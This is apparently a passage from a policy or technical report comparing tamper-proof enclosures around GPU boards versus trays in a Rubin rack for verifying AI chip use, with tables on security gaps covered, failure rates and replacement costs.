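In Rubin's rack, a larger enclosure could naturally surround either a board or a tray. A board holds two GPUs, a central processor and its memory modules. A tray holds two boards with their network cards.

| Gap | Enclosure around a board | Enclosure around a tray |
|---|---|---|
| Data links | Covers the processor link and memory modules | Also covers PCIe connections, but NVLink and network cables still leave |
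| Power and emissions | Mixes the signals of two GPUs; hides regulators | Mixes four; has room for filters and an inspector's probe |
| Flawed firmware or stolen signing key | Keeps tools off the firmware memory, but the chip still accepts bad signed code | Same |
| Forbidden use | Nothing by itself | Room for a separate monitor |
| False information | Ties the GPUs to one processor | Also has room for a clock with its own battery |
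| Copied attestation key | Another wall around the chip | Same, with more space between wall and chip |

The protected probe may be the most valuable addition, because both current-sensing experiments assume that the owner cannot interfere with the probe. A sealed tray could hold it behind the same wall as the GPUs. An independent clock would also make it harder to make a licence last longer than intended. But only an enclosure around the whole rack would contain the NVLink connections, because they run from the tray to separate switch trays.

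Repair is expensive. The figures below assume that each GPU has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year and that the owner must replace the whole enclosure when the first one fails. They ignore failures of other parts, which would add to the cost of the larger enclosures.

| Enclosure | GPUs inside | Chance of a failure in a year | GPUs withdrawn a year, fleet of 100,000 | GPUs exposed per breach |
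|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package | 1 | 1% | 1,000 | 1 |
| Board | 2 | 2% | 1,990 | 2 |
| Tray | 4 | 3.9% | 3,940 | 4 |

At $30,000 per GPU, sealed trays would cost the owner about $88 million a year more than sealed packages. That is nearly 3 per cent of the fleet's value, already more than Petrie and Aarne think developers would accept in normal times. If each enclosure had the same false-alarm rate, false alarms would cost about the same either way, because losing 25 trays of four costs the same as losing 100 packages. An attacker who wanted the keys of 10,000 GPUs would have to break into 2,500 trays instead of 10,000 packages.

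A designer could also seal both the package and the tray. Opening the tray would suspend the GPUs' attestation until an inspector had checked and resealed the tray, while opening a package would destroy its key. A technician could then replace a failed GPU without losing the other three, if an inspector is available and both sides trust the new seal.
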